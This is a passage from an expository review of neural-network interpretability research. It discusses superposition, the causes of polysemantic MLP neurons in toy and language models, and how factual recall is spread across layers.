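When p is between one third and one half, the network can do better than opposite directions by using W = [0.71, 0.71] and outputting half the sum of the two features for each of them. This gives the right answer when both are on or both are off, and its expected error is p(1 − p), compared with 2p² for opposite directions. When only one feature is on, the output shows that something is present but not which feature it is. Tom McGrath found a regime of this kind, for features that are common and important,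 in an exact calculation published alongside the original paper.

### When features share a dimension

Importance also affects whether sharing is worthwhile. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, dropping it gives a loss of 0.1p, while storing the two in opposite directions gives a loss of 1.1p². Sharing then has the lower loss only when p is below about 0.09. As p falls past this point, the better arrangement switches abruptly from ignoring the second feature to giving it a full-length direction. Elhage and colleagues found similar jumps in their trained networks and called them phase changes.

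In one experiment, a network had to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. In other experiments, groups of features formed triangles and tetrahedra:

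| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Cosines between directions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |

When three feature directions form a triangle, a single active feature of strength 1 gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. If two features are active at strength 1, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

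The pentagon has errors even when only one feature is active, because that feature's two neighbors each get a reading of 0.31. An offset of −0.31 would remove this interference, but it would also reduce the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69.

The 2024 LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* criticizes the toy model because its loss penalizes any positive interference, however small, while a real network presumably learns to ignore small errors. In a space with d dimensions, at most 2d directions can avoid positive overlaps with one another. That limit is 8,192 directions in 4,096 dimensions, whereas millions fit if small overlaps do no harm. The polygons may therefore be a poor guide to how features are arranged in a large model.

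Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain the jumps by treating dimensions as a limited budget. They define the capacity of feature i, which is also the last column of the table, as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The capacity is 1 if no other direction overlaps with this one, and the capacities of all features add up to at most d. If moving a little capacity from one feature to another lowered the loss, the network wouldn't yet be at its best. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions must therefore gain equally from a little more capacity. A feature gets a whole dimension if it would still gain more than the others when it already has nearly all of one, and it gets nothing if it would gain less than the others from the start.

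Scherlis and colleagues worked out exactly when features share neurons in a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features with too few neurons. Features share neurons only if their kurtosis, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values, is above 3. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and then takes one of two opposite values, its kurtosis is 1/p, so such features share neurons only if p is below one third.

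Suppose a feature with importance 1 is just valuable enough to get a whole dimension. At p = 0.01, a feature with importance 0.5 gets 0.49 of a dimension, one with importance 0.1 gets 0.08, and one below about 0.02 gets nothing. At p = 0.2, features with importance up to 0.5 get nothing. Rarer features therefore share dimensions over a much wider range of importance. The exact figures apply only to independent features and squared error. In this model, all the features that share dimensions form one large group instead of small polygons.

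Features of real text are far from independent. For example, "Rome" and "Italy" often occur together. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which such features have positively overlapping directions, so that each helps the network reconstruct the other. Interference is then useful information instead of noise. A researcher who finds that two related features overlap therefore can't assume that the model had too few dimensions to separate them.

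### Computing with shared neurons

A language model has to compute new features from old ones as well as store them. To recognize a French question, for example, it must combine "French" with "question". The neurons in an MLP layer can do this because they apply a nonlinear function, and the question is whether n neurons can compute many more than n such combinations.

In principle, a network can also detect combinations of features that are in superposition. Shi and colleagues review a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that detects every pair in a set of on/off features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features, and its activation is the number of these that are on, minus one, or zero if that is negative. When "French" and "question" are both on, every neuron connected to both has an activation of at least 1, so a later layer can detect the pair by averaging those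 neurons. Suppose each neuron connects to a random 5% of the features, and the text is a French recipe, so "French" and "recipe" are on but "question" is off. Of the neurons connected to both "French" and "question", only the 5% that are also connected to "recipe" have an activation of 1. The average across all the neurons connected to both "French" and "question" is then 0.05, which is too small to be mistaken for the pair. Each neuron helps detect a vast number of pairs, so it would look highly polysemantic.

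As the number of features grows, the number of neurons this construction needs grows much more slowly than the number of pairs, but the construction is still far from practical. Shi and colleagues calculate that one factor in the bound is already about 25 billion for a million features. The construction also works only when few features are on at once.

Adler and Shavit (2024) found that computing features requires a much wider layer than storing them. The number of dimensions needed to store sparse on/off features grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. But if a layer must be able to compute any chosen list of pair detectors in any order, its weights have to encode which list it is. Specifying the order of a million detectors takes about 18.5 million bits. The number of detectors is therefore limited roughly by the number of weights, or by the square of the layer's width.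 An MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 176 million weights and 14,336 neurons, so this limit still allows many more detectors than neurons. The limit doesn't apply to a single fixed task with a regular structure, such as detecting all pairs.

It is less certain whether training finds solutions like these. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute absolute values with shared neurons. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. The network had a lower loss than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which Braun and colleagues took as a sign that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the experiment's setup had accidentally added a small linear mixture of the features to the target. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixture.

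Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixture. Trained on squared error, their network again served half the features and dropped the rest. But when they used the fourth power of the error instead, it learned a shared code, in which each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. They tested the code by moving one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, and the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried.

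The loss may matter so much because a network that shares neurons makes many small errors, while one that drops features makes a few large ones. Under squared error, ten errors of 0.4 add up to 1.6, more than a single error of 1. If errors are raised to the fourth power instead, the ten add up to only 0.26, while the single error still counts as 1. Language models train on cross-entropy, so neither result transfers to them directly.

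### Linsefors's case against superposition in MLP neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer, but not among its MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained models at or near full capacity, because a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. Linsefors presents it as a current belief and gives four reasons, two of which concern noise.

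Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Neurons already pick up errors when they read from the residual stream. If they also stored features in superposition, their outputs would contain further errors, which later neurons would read. If each of 32 layers added an independent error of 0.1 to the reading of a feature and nothing removed it, the total error would reach about 0.57, enough to make absent features look present.

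A network could correct these errors during computation. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors, which doubles the depth. Linsefors thinks error correction is probably not worthwhile. This seems plausible if half of the layers do nothing but correct errors, but a more efficient method may exist. For example, Adler and Shavit's construction avoids accumulating errors, although the number of neurons it needs rises steeply when more than two features can be active at once.

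Another reason is that the residual stream needs much more compression than the neurons do. Llama-3.1-8B has 112 neurons for every dimension of its stream, so even if each neuron had a single, distinct meaning, their outputs would have to overlap in the stream. This explains well why superposition would appear in the stream first, but it explains less about superposition in the neurons, because nobody knows how many features a model would compute if it had more neurons.

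The remaining reason comes from an experiment. Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* introduces adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which splits a model's weights into simple subcomponents so that only a small fraction are needed to account for the model's behavior on any one input. Linsefors points out that VPD finds fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the layers computed many more functions than they have neurons, one would expect VPD to find more active subcomponents than neurons. However, the count would be too low if VPD merged similar functions or missed rare ones.

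Language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu et al., 2026) shows how to build an MLP, without any training, that stores facts roughly as compactly as information theory allows. Its capacity depends on its number of weights, so it can hold far more facts than it has neurons. This doesn't necessarily contradict Linsefors, because a fact need not be a feature. A layer could turn the features of "Colosseum" into those of "Rome" without having a separate direction for the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome.

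Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once also fits Linsefors's view, but some evidence on early layers doesn't fit it. The three neurons that together identify "social security" in the study by Gurnee and colleagues look very much like superposition among neurons. The argument from noise is weak here because two such phrases never end at the same token. Linsefors may be right about most MLP neurons but wrong about those that recognize word combinations.

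### Evidence from trained language models

The clearest example of interference in a trained transformer comes from a model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) calculated how strongly each of the model's 4,096 input tokens directly raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The token "IN" directly raises the score of "utions" more than that of any other token. Yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make the model's predictions worse.

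Such a connection exists because the model can't set each value separately. There are about 16.8 million pairs of tokens, but the model computes all their values from two matrices with about 2.1 million numbers in total, through a stream of 256 dimensions. Strengthening one useful connection therefore changes many others. Other parts of the model outweigh the connection to "utions", so it still correctly predicts, for instance, that the capitalized word "ACETYLCHOLIN" ends in "E".

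Turner and colleagues then expanded the whole model into about 331 million direct connections of this kind, using a transcoder to break up the MLP layer. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, while removing 85% raised it by 0.1. A connection's size was a poor guide to its usefulness. Even with a perfect list of features, someone reading the model's largest weights to find out what it had learned would find many connections like the one to "utions". The helpful connections still outnumbered the original model's parameters, so removing the ineffective ones doesn't leave a small model. The "utions" example is strong evidence of interference in the residual stream because it doesn't depend on the transcoder, but it isn't evidence about MLP neurons, and larger models have far more dimensions.

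Evidence from larger models is more indirect. Language models improve in a regular way as they get wider, and Yizhou Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that superposition is the cause. In their toy model of width d, every feature has a direction and the squared overlaps between directions average 1/d. The loss is also proportional to 1/d, so doubling the width halves it. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu's group then fitted open language models and found that the part of the loss that depends on width is proportional to 1/d^0.91, with an uncertainty of ±0.04 in the exponent. Doubling the width therefore divides that part of the loss by about 1.9.

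The match is close, but other explanations could predict a similar number. The exponent in the toy model also changes if feature frequencies fall off steeply enough. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and examined the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into scores. A typical model has many more tokens than dimensions, so the tokens' vectors have to overlap there. Shi and colleagues conclude that these measurements support a particular reading of the final matrix but don't show what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A better test would change the model's width or the feature frequencies and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

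The number of active neurons suggests that features in real models aren't simply independent random directions. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token and has a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions. If each of these neurons wrote its own feature with strength 1 in a random direction, the interference would be √(286,000/5,376), or about 7.3. That much interference would make it impossible to distinguish a feature that is present from one that is absent. Many of the neurons must therefore write related features, write very weakly, or cancel one another.

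Features may not even be directions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks, depending on the vector's length when it is added to the model's activations. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward one task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated one. Neither should happen if a vector's length only measured how strongly a feature is present and adding two vectors only combined their features. These results show that treating features as directions that add up can fail in ordinary language models, but because Hewitt optimized the vectors to behave this way, they don't show how the model's own features normally behave.

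### What polysemantic neurons leave open

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, although people often use the two terms as synonyms. For example, two neurons might represent one feature with activations of (0.8, 0.6) and a second with (−0.6, 0.8). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there are only as many features as neurons, and the two directions are at right angles. Rotating the axes would recover each feature exactly, with no interference, so the features aren't in superposition.

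Superposition is also possible without polysemantic neurons. In the arrangement that Linsefors expects, each neuron could have one meaning while the neurons' output vectors overlap in the residual stream. Someone counting polysemantic neurons would then find no superposition, even though the model relies on it heavily.

To demonstrate superposition in a layer, researchers have to show that the layer holds more features than it has dimensions and that the features' values can still be read. This is easy in a toy model because the features are known. In a language model, researchers first have to find the features. Using a sparse autoencoder doesn't show how many there are, because its designers choose the number of directions in advance.

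Being able to read a feature also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues show that even an MLP layer with suitable random weights lets us read whether any two on/off features are both on, with errors that shrink as the layer gets wider. A test for "French question" could therefore succeed on a layer that never learned to recognize French questions. Researchers can rule this out only by changing the feature and finding that the model's behavior changes too.

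Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, also report that counterintuitive combinations of features carry over between language models with different architectures and training. If models packed unrelated features together arbitrarily, we would expect the combinations to differ between models. The finding doesn't rule out superposition, since models trained on similar text may benefit from overlapping the same features. But it suggests that the combinations reflect associations in the data, even when people can't see what the features have in common.

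Even according to the 2024 LessWrong post on the distinction, superposition probably causes a substantial share of polysemantic neurons, and the post doesn't demonstrate another cause in a real model. Cammarata, who helped find the vision circuit used to introduce the idea, now thinks the circuit was misinterpreted.

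## Causes of polysemantic neurons other than superposition

A neuron can have several meanings even in a network that has more neurons than features. Random initial weights can cause this, and so can feature directions that don't line up with individual neurons. In other cases, the inputs that activate a neuron only look unrelated because researchers missed something they share, such as a spelling or a shape. Widening a layer should reduce superposition, but it may do little to make neurons readable when they have several meanings for one of these other reasons.

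### Chance at the start of training

A network's random initial weights make each neuron respond slightly more to some features than to others. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show that if the same neuron happens to respond most strongly to both dogs and airplanes, training may strengthen both responses. They call this incidental polysemanticity, because the network doesn't need it to reach a low loss.

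A preliminary report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism with a small network trained to reproduce n features using m neurons. Each input contains one feature, and a penalty on the activations favors using few neurons. Training to reproduce the features strengthens each weight between a feature and a neuron in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks it by a fixed amount. Suppose a training step adds 10% to each weight and the penalty subtracts 0.01. A weight of 0.2 then grows by 0.01, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks by 0.005. Eventually each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one that responded to it most at the start.

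The chance that the same neuron starts out responding most to two given features is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m). In about half of them, the two weights have the same sign. The network then confuses the two features, and training weakens at least one of the weights. In the other half the signs are opposite, as with the two features that shared one dimension in the toy model of superposition, so both can stay. For 256 features, the expected numbers are:

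| Neurons | Collisions | Polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 2 | 1 |

Experiments with 256 to 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula. With 256 neurons, the network could give every feature its own neuron, yet the formula predicts that about a quarter of the neurons will represent two features. The expected number of these shared neurons falls to one only when there are 64 times as many neurons as features.

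If the same formula applied to an MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 neurons, 5,000 features would produce about 436 polysemantic neurons. In a gated neuron, the two features would be at opposite poles, so an audit that looks for one main job per pole, like the Qwen3-32B audit, wouldn't reveal the mixture.

However, developers rarely train language models with the activation penalty used in this small network, as *Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges. Lecomte and colleagues show that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, mentions a related idea about dropout, a training method that switches off random units. Dropout encourages the network to store each feature in several units, which leaves fewer units dedicated to a single feature.

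In a comment under the preliminary report, a reader raised a more serious problem: the network's inputs never contain two features at once. If a dog and an airplane appear together, their opposite activations cancel, and the network detects neither. The reader predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and might disappear, if features often occurred together. The reply was that unrelated features seldom occur together in practice, but that someone should measure the effect. As in the toy model, sharing a neuron does very little harm if the two features rarely occur together. Chance should therefore have the most lasting effect on rare features. But superposition also mixes rare features, so we can't identify the cause from their rarity.

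Making the layer wider is a better way to tell superposition from chance collisions. Superposition should largely disappear once there are enough neurons for all the features, while many chance collisions would remain. The preliminary report also suggests separating two features that share a neuron by copying the neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. Success wouldn't identify the cause, because the extra neuron would also help if the layer had too few neurons for its features.

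Other experiments confirm that a network's starting weights affect how many of its neurons become polysemantic. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) started neurons with a negative offset, which makes them harder to activate, and more of them ended up with a single meaning. When features were very rare, the network learned so slowly that weight decay removed most of the offset before it could help.

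### Features that don't line up with neurons

Features can also share neurons without interfering at all, like the two features at right angles with activations of (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). If the first is "French", the second is "question" and the neurons are gated, four kinds of text give these values:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for "French" | Reading for "question" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
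| French statement | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| English question | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| French question | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| English statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who looked only at neuron 2 would call it polysemantic. Neuron 1 is even more confusing, because it responds to French and to questions but hardly at all to French questions. Yet the readings given by dot products with the two directions are exactly right in every row. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether feature directions overlap and a decoder can still recover the features, rather than by what single neurons respond to.

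The table also suggests a test for superposition. If features are in superposition, readings of them get less accurate as more of them are active at once, whereas features at right angles can all be active without any error. To run this test on a language model, researchers would first have to find the features' directions.

The nonlinearity in an MLP layer encourages features to align with individual neurons during training, but this effect may be weak. Much of it comes from inputs that contain two features at once, and if these are rare, noise or weight decay may have more influence on the alignment.

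This explanation works better for gated neurons than for older ones, whose activations can't fall below zero. If every feature only raises activations, each product in the dot product of two patterns is zero or positive, so the sum can be zero only if no neuron takes part in both. Two such features at right angles can't share a neuron. (A feature could still lower the activation of an older neuron if something else had raised it first.)

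A calculation can also require neurons that respond to two things. For example, a network can multiply x and y by using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A network can compute the product xy as (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. With x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. The neurons that approximate the first square respond when x is large and also when y is large. A researcher who varied x and y separately would call them polysemantic, although there are only two quantities and the network has room to represent each separately. But the neurons could equally be described as representing x + y, in which case they have one meaning.

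A neuron could signal one thing with a weak activation and another with a strong one, much as the effect of Hewitt's steering vector depended on its length. A network could also label items with something like binary numbers. Three on/off units can label eight unrelated items, with each unit on for four of them without standing for anything. Mathematicians have built networks that memorize data this way, but these often need extremely precise weights, which training probably doesn't find. Such explanations may apply to a few seemingly mixed neurons in language models, but probably not to the ones whose triggers have nothing in common.

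### Words with several meanings

A neuron that fires on "bank" in a text about loans and again in a text about rivers looks polysemantic to someone who compares meanings. It may simply detect the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap between neurons comes from shared words and how much from shared meanings. They chose 407 nouns and verbs with clearly different senses from a collection of text in which people had labeled the sense of each word. They then compared the MLP activations at these words for four kinds of sentence pairs, such as:

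| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | bank loan, bank account | bank loan, river bank |
| Different word | river bank, riverside | bank loan, green apple |

Their main measure takes the overlap for pairs that share only a word, subtracts the overlap for pairs that share only a meaning, and divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest of the four overlaps. If sharing a word adds a to the overlap and sharing a meaning adds b, this ratio is (a − b)/(a + b). It is 1 if only the word matters and 0 if both matter equally.

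The ratio was positive in all nine models tested, which have between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones, which means the word's share of the combined effect fell from about 87% to about 65%. In Llama-2-70B, the largest model, the ratio averaged 0.45, which means the word accounted for a little under three quarters of the combined effect.

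Part of this effect comes from the input. Token vectors have ratios of 0.71 to 0.88 before any layer has acted on them. Ait Hou and Hwa write that a higher ratio inside the MLP layers would show that the layers don't just inherit the effect. In GPT-2, most layers seem to have a lower ratio, so the results fit a simpler explanation: the layers receive a strong signal for the word and gradually add its meaning.

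Confusion between words and meanings seems to affect many comparisons without being the main reason why neurons count as polysemantic. Among neurons that a standard score flags as polysemantic, about 57% of the input pairs that activate the same neuron share a word, though this figure comes from text chosen for its ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score for shared words, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons stopped counting as polysemantic. A neuron that responds to both senses of "bank" can also respond to unrelated words. The correction may be too cautious, since it considered only the 50 neurons that detect each word most reliably.

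They also removed neurons from GPT-2 to test whether the distinction affects the model's predictions. Removing neurons that respond more strongly to one sense of a word raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Removing the same number of neurons that don't distinguish between the senses changed perplexity by less than 0.2. Removing neurons that respond more strongly to the other sense had an effect of only 0.55, less than the 0.64 change from removing random neurons, so the experiment is convincing only for the first sense.

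Shared words can also matter on the output side, as with the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found.

Broader comparisons have a similar problem. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60% of these neurons, twice the share expected by chance. But both kinds of review are in English, discuss films and use many of the same words, so one would expect a large overlap even if every neuron had one clear meaning.

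### Growth from a single pattern

The idea of polysemantic neurons became popular through image models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it partly to a 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, which showed a neuron that responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. The most famous example, neuron 4e:55 of the 2014 image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

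Cammarata, who worked on the original studies of InceptionV1, now thinks researchers misread this neuron. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) describes the new reading in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026): the neuron detects V shapes, including pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of some cars and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels push it in the negative direction.

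Researchers had missed the V shape partly because they studied images that an algorithm had generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The training data contained many cats and dogs, so the generated images included whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. To avoid this, Cammarata's team made the algorithm generate images that activate the network more like real images do, and also looked at what drives the neuron negative.

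Their second correction concerns the circuit through which many researchers first learned about superposition, in which information about cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. According to Leiphone, these neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks symmetrical, which helps recognize both cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the supposedly hidden combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

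Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining mixtures come from a process called recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends its response to something close to what it already detects, and then to something close to that. One language model neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone gives a vision example in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers extends to yellow things, round things and animals in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron an arbitrary mixture.

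Superposition can combine unrelated features because they rarely interfere. Recursive generalization requires a chain of related steps, which researchers can look for in copies of a model saved at different points in training. Older work on image models, summarized on an MIT CSAIL project page, confirms that neurons can change roles. Some switched from detecting roads to detecting cars during training, and a dog detector became a waterfall detector when researchers retrained the network on a different task. In both cases the new role seems to have replaced the old one, whereas Cammarata's explanation requires a neuron to keep its old triggers as it gains new ones.

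The retrained versions of InceptionV1 are the best evidence that a shortage of neurons wasn't what made the model's last layer hard to interpret. When Cammarata and colleagues first studied the model, they found almost no interpretable neurons in that layer. Cammarata then changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, while keeping the model's size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. The original architecture still produces deep layers that are hard to interpret, so not every neural network has neurons this interpretable. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

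Leiphone reports that Cammarata also tested an extreme shortage of neurons by cutting one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. Nothing could bypass this layer, so if a shortage of neurons leads to arbitrary mixtures, they should have appeared here. Instead, all ten neurons were interpretable. One, for example, combined ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This is a weaker test of superposition than it seems, because curves and circles appear in most images. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, neurons gain multiple meanings as features become rarer, and common features usually don't share neurons. A harder test would narrow a late layer, whose features are rare. The experiments with models of different sizes include rare features, but an image classifier has far fewer things to distinguish than a language model.

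### Links that people find afterwards

Researchers who accept any chain of associations can probably connect almost anything. For example, Tigges and colleagues found a "Colorado" neuron with a rare second role for "tornado". The two words end in the same letters, which fits the way "iy" grew into "diy". But Colorado also has many tornadoes, so the link could be about weather, or the two words could share a neuron by accident. All three explanations sound reasonable, and researchers can't choose between them from the neuron's triggers alone.

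People can also miss what a neuron's inputs have in common. Suppose a neuron fires on text about a gas getting warmer and on text about two different gases mixing. Someone who doesn't know much physics might call it polysemantic, although both events increase entropy.

An explanation of a neuron is more trustworthy if it predicts triggers that researchers did not use to form it. "V shape" does well on this test if researchers thought of it before they tried the fireboats, because "cats and cars" would not have predicted that fireboats trigger the neuron. The explanation should also predict what won't trigger the neuron, such as a cat with a round face. Researchers should also apply this test to random directions, because of what the BERT study found.

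One could test recursive generalization by removing a step in the proposed chain from the training data. If a model trained on text without "diy" still had a neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", the proposed chain would be wrong. So far the evidence from language models consists of preliminary audits and individual examples.

### Mixtures that recur across models

Researchers can test how much chance matters by looking for mixtures that recur across models. Gong and colleagues did this by comparing sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. They looked for pairs of features with very different descriptions whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.4, and kept the pairs that had a similar counterpart in the other model. This gave them 459,229 pairs. In one kind of pair, a feature for locations overlaps with one for data types in programming languages.

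Two language models checked each pair for a less obvious connection, and at least one of them found a plausible one for 27.7% of the pairs. In a stricter test on 3,800 pairs, GPT-5-mini had to choose which was more related, an overlapping pair or another pair with equally different descriptions but much less overlap. It chose the overlapping pair 64.3% of the time. If it always chose correctly when there was a real connection and guessed otherwise, about 29% of the pairs would have one, which is close to the first result.

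Gong and colleagues think that these findings challenge the idea that polysemanticity is an accident of training. The possible causes make different predictions:

| Cause | If the layer gets more neurons than features | If training starts from other random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Mixtures largely disappear | They recur if the data favor certain combinations |
| Chance | Many remain | Different features share neurons |
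| Misaligned axes | They can remain | They recur only if something favors the same axes |
| Shared words | They remain | They recur if the text is similar |
| Growth | Neurons become more specialized | They recur if the data determine the steps |

Recurring mixtures are evidence against chance as the main cause, but they don't show which other cause is responsible. They do rule out misaligned axes as an explanation of these particular overlaps, because features at right angles have a cosine of zero however they are oriented relative to the neurons. The loss can also favor mixing, as in the example with one neuron and four contexts, and it would favor the same mixtures in every model if the contexts share next tokens.

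Most pairs had no recognizable connection, but this may not count against recursive generalization, because a judge who sees only the two ends of a chain would often miss the connection. For example, "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated without "diy". Neither language model could connect a feature for Beethoven with one for frustration, but Gong and colleagues suggested that texts about Beethoven often mention his suffering from deafness. That may be right, though people can find links of this kind after the fact.

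The number of recurring pairs is also hard to interpret by itself. An autoencoder with 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs, and some will match by chance if two features count as counterparts whenever their descriptions are fairly similar. In addition, the study measured overlaps between learned directions in several parts of each model, not which features share an MLP neuron.

A more direct test would be to train one small transformer many times on the same text, starting from different random weights each time. If "Colorado" and "tornado" shared a neuron in most of the runs, the overlap would probably not be due to chance. Training again with "tornado" replaced by "twister" throughout the text would then show whether the words share a neuron because of their similar spelling or their association with weather.

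## How facts are spread across MLP neurons and layers

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a single fact could still depend on hundreds of them. Researchers usually study this with short prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a good model completes with "German". Early work suggested that facts like this are stored in particular MLP layers, perhaps even in particular neurons. Newer experiments suggest that several layers contribute to recalling one fact, although in at least one model a single neuron can give access to much of the model's information about a person or place.

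### From a name to an answer

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarizes the usual account, which has three stages. In the first, attention heads in early layers gather the name at its last token. In "Angela Merkel", the residual stream at "Angela" can't contain anything about "Merkel", because attention only carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the last token of the name is the first position with enough information to identify which Angela the prompt is about.

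MLP layers then add attributes of Merkel, such as her language, country and profession, to the stream at that position. Information about the relation, "mother tongue", reaches the last token, "is", where attention heads use it to extract the matching attribute from the stream at "Merkel". The model then predicts "German".

Loading attributes that may not be needed can be useful when the name comes before the relation. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the model has to process the name before it reaches the words that specify which attribute it needs. In the original word order, the layers at "Merkel" already have access to "mother tongue", so in principle they could look up only the language.

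Two earlier findings support the idea that attributes are present at the name. Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that for many relations, a simple, approximately linear transformation of the vector at the name's last token gives the attribute. Gottesman and Geva (2024) used the same vector to estimate how much information a model stores about an entity, before the model generated any text. The stages aren't always separate, though. When the relation follows the name, some of the lookup also happens in deeper layers, at the relation's tokens and at the end of the prompt.

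### Early attempts to locate facts

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2021) compares an MLP layer to a memory in which each neuron holds one entry. The neuron's input weights are the key, which detects a pattern in the stream, and its output vector is the value, which the neuron adds to the stream when the key matches. On the simplest reading, one neuron would detect "Angela Merkel" and add "German".

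Unlike an ordinary key-value memory, which returns one entry, an MLP layer returns a weighted sum of thousands. A fact could come from one large term in that sum or from many small terms that point in the same direction.

Damai Dai and colleagues (2022) looked for "knowledge neurons" in BERT, using several phrasings of each fact. They ranked neurons by integrated gradients, which estimates a neuron's effect on the answer by averaging the gradient over several activation levels. But a neuron can affect the answer without storing the fact.

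*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) shows that the neurons the method ranks highest may not store facts. Balogh applied the method to the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP layer, using 20 factual prompts. If the top neurons stored facts, prompts about Paris and Jupiter should have different top neurons. But eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Balogh had already identified these eight as part of a group of 27 neurons that adjust predictions in general, for instance by pushing them toward words like "the" and "and". Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, whereas removing neurons that stored the answer should have lowered it.

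Balogh concludes that these neurons route information that attention has already delivered. The experiment is good reason to be cautious about ranking neurons by influence, but the last layer of a model is a poor place to look for stored facts, because in the three-stage account the lookup happens much earlier. Balogh accepts that MLP layers in the middle of a model can promote correct attributes, and leaves open whether Dai's neurons in BERT store facts.

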